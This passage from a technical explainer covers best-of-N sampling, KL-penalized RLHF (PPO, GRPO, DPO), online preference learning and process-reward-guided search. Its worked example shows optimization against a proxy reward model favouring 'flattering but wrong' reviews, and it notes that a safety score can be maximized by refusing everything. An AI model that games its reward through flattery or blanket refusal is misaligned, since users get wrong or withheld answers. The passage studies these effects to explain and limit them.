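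Nobody knows that score in advance, so their method, Speculative Rejection, drops a fixed share of the candidates instead. It starts with far more responses than the GPU could hold if all were finished. Whenever memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the software stops the lowest-scoring share (half, for example) and continues the rest. On a single GPU, the method reached proxy rewards that ordinary best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. The benefit was smaller for the instruction-trained model because its responses were shorter, which left fewer chances to drop candidates.

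The risk is discarding a response that starts poorly but might have ended well. Reward models are normally trained on complete responses, so their scores for partial ones may be unreliable. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding* reports a substantial correlation between partial and final scores, and *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found something similar for reward models that score mathematical reasoning one step at a time. With one of these models, the score halfway through a step explained 63% of the variation in the score for the full step. Partial scores could still often be wrong about individual responses, but losing some good ones matters less when a search starts with thousands of candidates.

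### Stopping when the best so far is good enough

Another way to save computation is to let N vary. Some prompts yield a high-scoring response within a few samples, and a fixed N wastes the rest. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each sample as a box that contains an unknown prize and carries a penalty for opening it. If the distribution of prizes is known, the best rule is to stop as soon as a score exceeds the threshold at which the expected improvement from one more sample equals the penalty. In practice, the software has to estimate the distribution from the scores it has seen so far. The method matched best-of-N's reward with 15–35% fewer samples on average.

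Here the sizes of the scores matter again, since the software has to decide whether a likely improvement is worth paying for. The same threshold can't serve every prompt, because typical scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues therefore judge each score against an estimate of the prompt's 99th percentile. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use the winner's quantile directly. If the best response so far has quantile u, the expected improvement in quantile from N more samples is:

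N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With u = 0.9, another 16 samples would add 0.051 on average. With u = 0.99, they would add less than 0.001.

A threshold rule could in theory match best-of-40's proxy win rate of 40/41 with about half as many samples. A developer who knew the reward quantiles exactly could sample one response at a time and stop at the first in the top 2/41, which takes 20.5 samples on average. However, the resulting policy would be further from the base model, at 3.02 nats by Beirami and colleagues' formula for this rule, against 2.71 for best-of-40.

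Sampling one response at a time is also slow, so Jacobson and colleagues draw one batch and then decide whether to draw a second. In simulations with stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, this matched best-of-40's reward with 10.1% fewer samples. With exact quantiles it would have needed 25% fewer, so much of the possible reduction is lost in estimating how good the best response so far is. Their method also accounts for how long the first batch took, since a slow first batch is usually followed by a slow second one.

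### Use when the model is answering

WebGPT was an early system that used best-of-N to choose its final answers. Its best version sampled 64 answers per question, and people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to the sampling helped little, so the researchers left it out of the versions they evaluated.

In 2025 AI companies reported using similar methods on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic's description of experiments in which Claude worked through a problem several times independently. The researchers then chose an answer by majority vote, by having a second copy of the model check the work, or with a learned scoring function. For Claude 4, released later that year, Anthropic published additional scores on four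 benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench. Anthropic got these scores by sampling several responses and choosing one with "an internal scoring model", according to the fine print quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*.

All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a coding agent called OpenHands that attempted each problem several times. The software discarded changes that failed certain tests, and a critic model chose among the rest. The share of problems solved rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. This gain can't be attributed to the critic alone, because the tests also filtered the attempts.

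The selector can also be a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of AI judges for research agents, says that many evaluation and deployment pipelines choose among candidates this way. It found that judges were less accurate at picking the verified best candidate from a larger set than from a pair. This is to be expected, since each additional candidate is another chance for a worse one to score higher. Accuracy fell most when the judges had to compare long records of everything the agents had done. Developers usually test reward models on pairs, so the results may overstate how well a model will choose among many candidates.

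### Use for choosing training data

A developer can also run best-of-N before release and train the model on the best responses, which avoids sampling many responses for each user request. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat models. In each round, Meta sampled several responses per prompt from the most recent 70-billion-parameter model and trained it on the one with the highest reward. It also trained the smaller models on these responses. Until the fourth version, training on the highest-reward responses was the only training method that used the reward model.

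Selecting by one overall score had side effects. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then trained on the best samples from all earlier rounds as well. They say this fixed the problem but gave no figures.

They also found that as N rose to 100, the highest reward in a batch kept rising while the median stayed the same. How much there was to gain also depended on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more likely, so the responses vary more. The best temperature changed during training, so they had to keep adjusting it. For a model that had already been through RLHF, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when they drew between 10 and 100 samples.

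The method is still in use for specialised models. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) trained a recommendation model on written reasoning about users' histories. For each history, the researchers generated five pieces of reasoning and measured how useful each was for predicting the user's next choice. Discarding the unhelpful pieces achieved little, because there were few of them. Most of the gain came from keeping the best of the five, and this gain tended to be smaller on datasets where the five were close in usefulness. Other developers don't rank responses when a program can check the result. For another recommendation model, *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the first that passed the check.

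## Training a model towards high-reward responses

Best-of-N has to repeat its search for every request. Training the language model towards high proxy rewards may take a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once and can then answer each request with a single sample.

If training maximized only the proxy reward, the best policy would answer every prompt with its single highest-scoring response, however odd. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety score, which a model can maximize by refusing to answer anything. Developers therefore usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

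### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, the standard objective is:

objective = average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base)

β sets how strongly the objective penalizes KL divergence. With β = 0.1, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple formula. Multiply each response's base probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

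tilted(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over all responses y of base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

This is tilting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the proof, which is short:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(tilted(y)/base(y)) + β log Z.
2. The objective is the average of r(y) − β log(policy(y)/base(y)) over responses from the policy. Substituting for r(y) cancels the base probabilities and leaves the average of β log(tilted(y)/policy(y)) + β log Z.
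3. That average equals β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ tilted). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the tilted policy has the highest objective.

For the business-plan example with β = 0.1, the calculation is:

| Kind of response | Base probability | exp(reward/β) | Product | Probability after tilting |
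| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 148 | 134 | 12% |
| Excellent | 0.09 | 8,103 | 729 | 67% |
| Flattering but wrong | 0.01 | 22,026 | 220 | 20% |

The mean proxy reward rises from 0.54 to 0.87 and the mean true reward from 0.54 to 0.73, at a KL divergence of 1.72 nats. Best-of-20 would return nearly the same mixture (12% ordinary, 70% excellent and 18% flattering). One sample from the trained policy is therefore about as good as the highest-scoring of 20 samples from the base model.

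A larger β weakens the search. With β = 1, 13% of the reviews are excellent and under 2% are flattering. With β = 0.05, 55% are excellent and 45% are flattering.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Training approaches the solution by trial and error instead:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
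2. The reward model scores them. From each score, the software subtracts β × log(policy(y)/base(y)), which is positive if the response has become likelier than it was under the base model.
3. An update makes the responses that did better than expected likelier and the others less likely.
4. The updated policy writes the next batch.

The subtraction in step 2 explains where this process can settle. At the start, the policy is the base model, so there is nothing to subtract, and the flattering reviews have the highest adjusted reward, 1.0. As these reviews become more likely, their adjusted reward falls. Once the probabilities reach 12%, 67% and 20%, all three kinds of review have an adjusted reward of 0.70, so none does better than expected and the updates no longer favour any of them.

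Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, uses an extra network called the value model to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished response. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that followed it minus the reward the value model predicted. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and limits the effect of that ratio. With a limit of 0.2, making a token with a positive advantage more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain until the policy generates a new batch. This keeps the policy from changing too much in response to one batch.

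The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO can need four large networks in memory: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a copy of the base model. The value model is also hard to train, because the reward model usually gives only one score, at the last token. Xiong and colleagues describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to its settings.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which needs no value model because it uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the expected reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. All tokens in the response share that advantage. For example, if three ordinary reviews score 0.5 and one excellent review scores 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the advantage is −0.58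 for each ordinary review and 1.73 for the excellent one. In the original experiment, a learned reward model scored groups of 64 responses to mathematics questions, with β = 0.04. The 7-billion-parameter language model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If the excellent review had scored only 0.51, the advantages would have been the same. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that, partly for this reason, GRPO as published doesn't converge to the tilted policy. At convergence, its penalty also acts like KL(base ‖ policy), which averages over the base model's responses, whereas the standard penalty averages over the policy's. Removing the division and using the standard KL penalty restores the exponential formula. Their analysis leaves out the limit on probability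 ratios. They suggest that with β as small as 0.04, the rewards may largely determine the result anyway.

Some recent GRPO variants omit the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Without it, the policy stays near the base model only because the updates are small and training ends. Both papers used programs to check final answers, and these are harder to exploit than a reward model trained on preferences, so their choice is weak evidence for omitting the penalty when training on preferences.

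### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that developers can use the tilting formula in reverse. Instead of computing a policy from a reward, they can ask which reward would make a given policy the tilted one. The answer is β log(policy(y)/base(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. Putting this implied reward into the usual reward-model loss gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

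loss = −log sigmoid(β log(policy(chosen)/base(chosen)) − β log(policy(rejected)/base(rejected)))

Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the base model give to the two responses in each comparison, so training requires no separate reward model and no new samples.

Before training, the policy is the base model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of either response winning is 0.5. For the tilted policy in the business-plan example, the logarithm is 2.01 for an excellent review and −1.99 for an ordinary one. Multiplied by β = 0.1, these values differ by 0.4, which equals the difference between the proxy rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Each update raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong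 order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the two methods share a target only in an idealized sense. DPO's loss depends on the responses in the dataset and only weakly constrains how the remaining probability is spread over other responses, so overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. PPO applies the reward model and the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates as it trains.

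### Tilting compared with best-of-N

By construction, no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average proxy reward than the tilted policy. Best-of-N comes fairly close. If scores are normally distributed, tilting shifts the whole bell curve upwards, and a shift of x standard deviations has a KL divergence of x²/2. This allows a direct comparison:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-N (standard deviations) | Gain from tilting at the same divergence |
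| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

For a given divergence from the base model, the policy with the highest proxy win rate against it reweights the base model's responses by their reward quantiles rather than their scores. Best-of-16's win rate is only about 0.0001 lower at the same divergence.

The two methods differ much more when a score is badly wrong. Suppose the reward model gave the flattering reviews 2.0 instead of 1.0. Best-of-20 would still return them 18% of the time, because their rank hasn't changed. With tilting at β = 0.1, they would make up more than 99.9% of responses. Best-of-N never makes a response more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, whatever its score.

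Training the policy on the responses that best-of-N selects, as Meta did for Llama 2, teaches it to imitate best-of-N. Xiong and colleagues call this reward-ranked fine-tuning and describe it as a stable baseline with few settings to adjust. It needs no value model or advantage estimates, because the reward model is used only to choose the training examples.

Repeating the procedure from the new policy multiplies the effect. If imitation were perfect, a policy trained on the winners of best-of-4 would match best-of-4 sampling from the original policy, and the best of four samples from the new policy would be equivalent to best-of-16. A third round would reach best-of-64, although each round draws only four samples per prompt. Real imitation is imperfect, and responses may lose variety from round to round, as Llama 2's rhyming poems suggest.

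Tilting compounds in a similar way. In an iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* replaces the base model with the current policy at the start of each round. If the rewards stayed the same, two rounds of exact tilting at β = 0.1 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in one round but not how far it moves in total. (In that version, the developers also retrain the reward model on the new policy's responses, mixed with 10% older data.)

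### Why a separate reward model helps

A reward model can't contain information that wasn't in the comparisons used to train it, and its scores for new samples don't add any. Yet online training, in which a reward model judges the policy's own samples, has generally produced better models than offline training, such as DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

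They first proved that both routes end at the same policy in an idealized setting, where the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and training always finds the optimum. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover.

They then compared the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of open models. They trained both versions with DPO to keep the comparison fair. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same network, and had it rank 25 of the policy's own summaries of each post. They used the best summary as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training did better for the same number of updates. It also improved a policy already trained with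 offline DPO, without any new human data. When they varied the number of human comparisons, the win rate from online training stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

Swamy and colleagues considered several existing explanations. One is that a policy learns more from its own samples, a view that *AERO* (2026) attributes to two earlier studies. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained on the old data labels those samples, and that in principle one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. Another explanation is that DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the base model where comparisons are sparse. That probably contributes, but other researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap.

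Extra samples might also make optimization easier even if they are redundant, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training data by adding summaries of other posts, but the win rate barely changed. They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. When all comparisons came from a single policy, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, online training still improved on offline DPO.

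The last of these explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. In the experiments, reward models chose better among many samples than DPO's implied rewards did. But they also better predicted held-out comparisons similar to those in training, and that advantage needs an explanation too.

Swamy and colleagues think training against a reward model can work better than offline DPO because, for many tasks, learning to judge a response is simpler than learning to produce a good one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. In a maze, a reward model only has to check whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every square. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a simple reward model but not a complicated policy. Training against that reward model then narrows the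 search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens, so training it still requires learning the right probability for each early token, which depends on the rewards of all the ways the response might continue. A reward model only scores the finished text, and reinforcement learning then has to learn the token probabilities.

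This explanation predicts that online training shouldn't help when judging a response is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes them much easier to produce. Online training then added at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the preference judgments with ROUGE-L, a measure that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. Judging a summary this way effectively requires knowing the reference, which is also enough to produce a good summary by copying it. Online training didn't improve the scores, but a second pass of offline DPO improved them slightly, so they had not reached their ceiling.

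Other explanations could also account for these results. Two-word summaries vary little, so the best and worst of 25 may hardly differ, and any method that learns from the contrast would gain less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the references for new posts, so it is probably just inaccurate. The Sudoku test is indirect, since summaries of other posts may not help in the same way as more of the policy's own summaries of the same posts. Nobody measured how complex the reward models and policies were. The most direct evidence that the reward models were simple is that selecting samples with a reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as using one of the same size, but that could also happen if there were too few comparisons for a larger reward model to be useful.

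Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute their hypothesis, and they say the other factors may also contribute. The gap should disappear with enough data, but they didn't have enough to observe this. On the evidence so far, the generation-verification gap seems a good explanation for summarization and a plausible one elsewhere.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The argument that a reward model adds no information doesn't apply if people compare the policy's new responses during training, because these comparisons add information about the kind of text the policy now writes. Xiong and colleagues argued for collecting new comparisons because a fixed dataset would have to cover the whole space of responses to guarantee a good result. Their iterative version of DPO alternates between training and collecting new comparisons.

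It is less clear which responses people should compare. The simplest approach is to sample from the current policy and rely on its randomness for variety, as early online methods did according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Researchers call this greedy sampling because the policy, though still random, favours responses with a high reward under the current estimate. The alternative is to seek out responses whose reward is uncertain. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes one such method, XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to online DPO so that the policy tries responses the initial model would rarely give.

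In most learning problems, greedy sampling can get stuck on an option that looked good early. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents this. Regret is how far a policy falls short, on the penalized objective, of the policy tilted by the true reward. Over T rounds of comparisons, total regret grows only in proportion to log T. In the experiments, the greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones.

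Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* how much this depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two tilted policies give to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Comparisons collected under earlier policies therefore remain informative about later ones when β is large. The same factor appears in their bound on the greedy method's regret. It is about 7 for β = 1 but about 485 million for β = 0.1, the setting used in the business-plan example, where the bound is practically useless. The bound for a method with an exploration bonus does not include this factor, though it depends on how complex the possible reward functions are.

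They also ran a small simulation with three prompts, three possible responses and numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Greedy sampling had lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, and deliberate exploration had lower regret when it was very weak. This matches the theory, though three responses are far fewer than all the texts a language model could produce.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee under a less demanding criterion, which counts only the reward lost when the fitted reward model fails to rank the best response first. Under greedy sampling, the total reward lost stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. The proof assumes a clear margin between the best response and every other one, which is a strong assumption for language because changing a comma may make a response no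 worse. Finding the top-ranked response among all possible ones is also infeasible, so in practice a developer would have to use an approximation such as best-of-N.

The largest experiment favours deliberate exploration. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind on up to 200,000 varied prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model then predicted which response in each possible pair would win, and the software requested a judgment on the pair they disagreed about most. One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The networks disagreed most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." They disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a judgment on that pair would teach the reward model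 almost nothing.

With fewer than 20,000 judgments, this method matched offline training on 200,000. The researchers estimate that a million judgments would match a billion offline, but that is an extrapolation far beyond their data. The tenfold saving comes from both the choice of pairs and updating the policy and reward model after every 64 judgments. These frequent updates helped considerably even when the pairs were random. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The versions they tried without a reward model were not competitive, which is consistent with the findings of Swamy and colleagues.

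A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments, stood in for human annotators in the experiment. It made all the choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula and also measured the final win rates. Human annotators disagree about what they value, and they may have no shared preference on some of the pairs where the 100 networks differ most. The reward model being trained would learn less from a human judgment on such a pair than it did from a simulated one.

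## Steering a response while it is being written

Best-of-N and the training methods score a response only when it is complete. If a review of the business plan goes wrong in its second sentence, the language model still writes the rest before the reward model can reject it. The language model also writes only one ending for a promising opening, and that ending may be bad.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a toy problem in which searching through complete responses is very inefficient. A base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely at every position, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. With 20 letters, a complete string is acceptable with probability (2/3)^20, so finding one takes about 3,300 strings, or 66,500 letters, on average. Rejecting each c as it appears and drawing again takes only about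 30 letters. In terms of coverage, a policy that never writes c makes each letter at most 1.5 times as likely as the base model does, but makes a whole acceptable string 1.5^20, or about 3,300, times as likely.

A forbidden letter is easy to detect as text is written, but steering a review requires a score for the unfinished text, and a reward model trained on complete responses may not score it well. Speculative Rejection can use these scores even if they are imprecise, because it only has to drop weak candidates from a large pool.

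### The value of an unfinished response

The value of an unfinished response is the average reward of the complete responses the base model would write from it. A first sentence that is useless as an answer on its own can therefore have a high value, if the responses the base model would write from it have a high average reward.

To sample from the tilted distribution, one needs a slightly different average. Let W(partial) be the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's completions of a partial response. Then the rule for the next token is:

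tilted(token | partial) = base(token | partial) × W(partial + token) / W(partial)

If the software draws every token by this rule, it produces each complete response with exactly its tilted probability. Multiplying the factors for all the tokens cancels every W except the last, which is exp(reward/β) for the complete response, and the first, which is Z.

In the business-plan example, suppose that a review can open in two ways. If it opens with general comments, it always turns out ordinary. If it opens with the costs, it turns out excellent 90% of the time and flattering but wrong 10% of the time. The three kinds of review then have the same base probabilities as before. With β = 0.1:

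| Opening | Base probability | Value | W | Probability after tilting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General comments | 0.90 | 0.50 | 148 | 12% |
| The costs | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9,495 | 88% |

The last W is 0.9 × 8,103 + 0.1 × 22,026. After an opening about the costs, the same rule gives an excellent ending a probability of 77% and a flattering one 23%. Overall, 67% of reviews are excellent, 20% flattering and 12% ordinary. Tilting complete responses gives the same percentages, but here the model writes only one review and discards nothing.

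The plain value can't always replace W. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a value of 0.5, but W is 148 for the first and about 11,000 for the second, because later choices can still steer the response towards the good ending. The value can replace W in the formula when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the target is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. In that case, the value is the chance of ending up correct.

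Computing exact values requires averaging over every possible ending. Sampling many endings for every candidate token would take far more compute than best-of-N, so developers train a network to predict the values.

### Reweighting the next token

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues at Google developed an early general version of this approach, called controlled decoding, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). They left the base model unchanged and trained a second network, the prefix scorer, to predict the value after each token. It can be trained in two ways. The first is to sample responses from the base model and use each response's final reward as the target at every token. The second is to use the scorer's own average prediction one token later as the target, and the actual reward only at the end. The second method also works on responses that the base model didn't write.

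As the model writes its answer, the software multiplies each token's base probability by an exponential of that token's predicted value. Because it uses the plain value rather than W, it solves a token-by-token version of the KL-penalized objective and doesn't sample exactly from the tilted distribution.

In the 2023 experiments, token-by-token steering hardly improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of dialogue, probably because the scorers were too inaccurate. On pairs of complete responses, they agreed with human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. But the approach makes the reward easy to change. Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty without retraining anything. Their scorers also worked with base models they hadn't been trained on.

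### Best-of-N on blocks

A developer can instead sample K candidates for the next block of, say, 32 tokens, keep the one with the highest predicted value, and repeat until the response ends. If a block is as long as the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-N. With shorter blocks, the user can start reading once the first one is chosen.

When the reward was the length of the response, Mudgal and colleagues matched best-of-50 by choosing among six candidates for each block. On helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing blocks worked much better than reweighting tokens but didn't match best-of-N, and smaller blocks generally gave worse results. Choosing blocks didn't match best-of-N on summary quality either. Length is presumably much easier than helpfulness to predict from half a response.

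*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger advantage. Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block scored higher than best-of-16 on the lowest of several rewards, while generating about a quarter as much text. But the two methods apply different amounts of search pressure. Applying the best-of-N KL formula to each block shows that four candidates in each of 16 blocks can move the policy up to 10.2 nats from the base model, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

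Repeated selection also exploits a scoring mistake at each step. In the business-plan example, choosing the best of four openings and then the best of four endings returns a flattering review 12% of the time, compared with 4% for best-of-4, which writes the same amount of text. Selecting in blocks gives a slightly higher mean proxy reward (0.65 against 0.64) but a lower mean true reward (0.55 against 0.63).

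In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model for long mathematical reasoning on 2.5 million reasoning traces. They used it to choose blocks and then to weight a majority vote over the final answers. On competition problems, this method was more accurate than best-of-N and an ordinary majority vote, and it matched the ordinary vote's accuracy with less computation.

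### Process reward models

A mathematical solution divides fairly naturally into steps. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the complete answer. Developers label the steps in several ways, and the meaning of a step's score depends on the labeling method.

One way to label the steps of a solution is to have people mark each step as correct or incorrect up to the first mistake. A model trained on these labels estimates whether a step is *correct*. Another way is to sample several completions from each partial solution and record the share that reach the right answer. These Monte Carlo labels need no human judgment of the steps. They estimate the partial solution's *value*, which is the chance that the model writing the completions will reach the right answer from there. A step that only restates the problem is correct, but it may not increase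 that chance.

A language model can also label the steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that showing the model the reference answer can make its labels worse, because it then tends to approve faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers and reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. Taking repeated judgments and voting on each step separately produced slightly better process reward models, which scored 67.5 against 66.4 on a test of finding faulty steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used no step labels and still improved accuracy in both best-of-N and tree search. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding final-answer labels to a fixed set of step labels substantially improved beam search.

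The best-known early results were encouraging, but later comparisons are much more mixed. According to *PROMISE* (2026), Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that scoring each step worked better than scoring whole answers, and Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model given extra computation at answering time could beat one 14 times its size on some tasks.

### Beam search and tree search

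Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once. At each step, the language model writes several continuations of each one, the process reward model scores them all, and the software keeps the few with the highest scores.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search on 5,975 questions with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. With four partial solutions and four continuations of each, using a process reward model to score steps raised accuracy over a single sample by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When steps were scored by how predictable they were to the language model that wrote them, one model didn't improve and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. Dalal and colleagues didn't compare beam search with best-of-N, so the gains show that the process reward model's scores were informative, but not that beam search was the best way to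 use them.

They also derive a limit on the useful number of candidates per step, 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)), where Δ is how much better a correct candidate is than an incorrect one and σ is the typical scoring error. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8 candidates, and if it is three times σ, about 91. But the derivation assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many there are. If a fixed share were correct, extra candidates would never make the choice worse under the kind of random error the derivation assumes. The losses in the experiment therefore probably came from scores that systematically favored fluent but wrong steps.

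Monte Carlo tree search can return to earlier branches. In each round, it follows a promising branch, with some allowance for branches it has rarely tried. It then adds a step and lets the language model finish the solution. The finished solution's score updates the average for every step along the path. This estimates a step's value from complete solutions rather than from a direct score for unfinished text.

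*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these searches with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 solved 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. A search that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree solved only 46%. The process reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the tree searches relied on early scores, which were the least reliable. The study tested only one language model and one process reward model.

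### Copying promising partial responses

Particle methods use the scores to set probabilities instead of always keeping the top candidates:

1. The language model starts N responses, called particles, and extends each by one step.
2. The process reward model gives each partial response a weight.
3. The software draws N partial responses at random in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, so it usually copies the promising ones and drops the weak ones.
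4. The language model extends the new set, and the process repeats until the responses are complete.

Suppose one of ten partial reviews of a business plan opens with the costs and nine open with general comments. With the exact values of W as weights, each draw picks the costs opening with probability 0.88, so about nine of the next ten partial reviews are copies of it. These copies share an opening but can still end differently. If none of the ten opens with the costs, which happens 35% of the time, there is no costs opening to copy.

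*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on MATH500 with a budget of 64 generated solutions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, best-of-N solved 58.6% of the problems, a parallel form of beam search 65.7%, and the particle method 74.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, the figures were much closer, at 83.0%, 85.4% and 87.0%. The methods generated similar amounts of text, but total computation wasn't equal because the particle method scored every step, while best-of-N scored only complete answers.

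In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether such averages hide losses on particular problems. They ran both methods 100 times on each MATH500 problem, with 32 particles or samples. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems.

They also proved that a particle method approaches the desired distribution if the values are accurate enough and no step needs to become much likelier than under the base model. The number of particles in their guarantee grows with the square of the number of steps. Even with perfect values, the standard method needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps, because the random copying introduces errors. The theory didn't predict which scores would work best on mathematics, though. Exaggerating the differences between scores often made the scores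 less accurate by the theory's measure but led to more correct answers. This is plausible, since solving a problem takes only one correct answer, not the right mixture of correct answers.

### Whether steering is worth the computation

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison because it reports both the amount of text generated and the total computation. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model answered questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and 7-billion-parameter models scored its work.

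| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Trillions of operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote over 25 answers | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote over 25 complete answers, weighted by score | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search by correctness of steps | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search by chance of success | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search by chance of success, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
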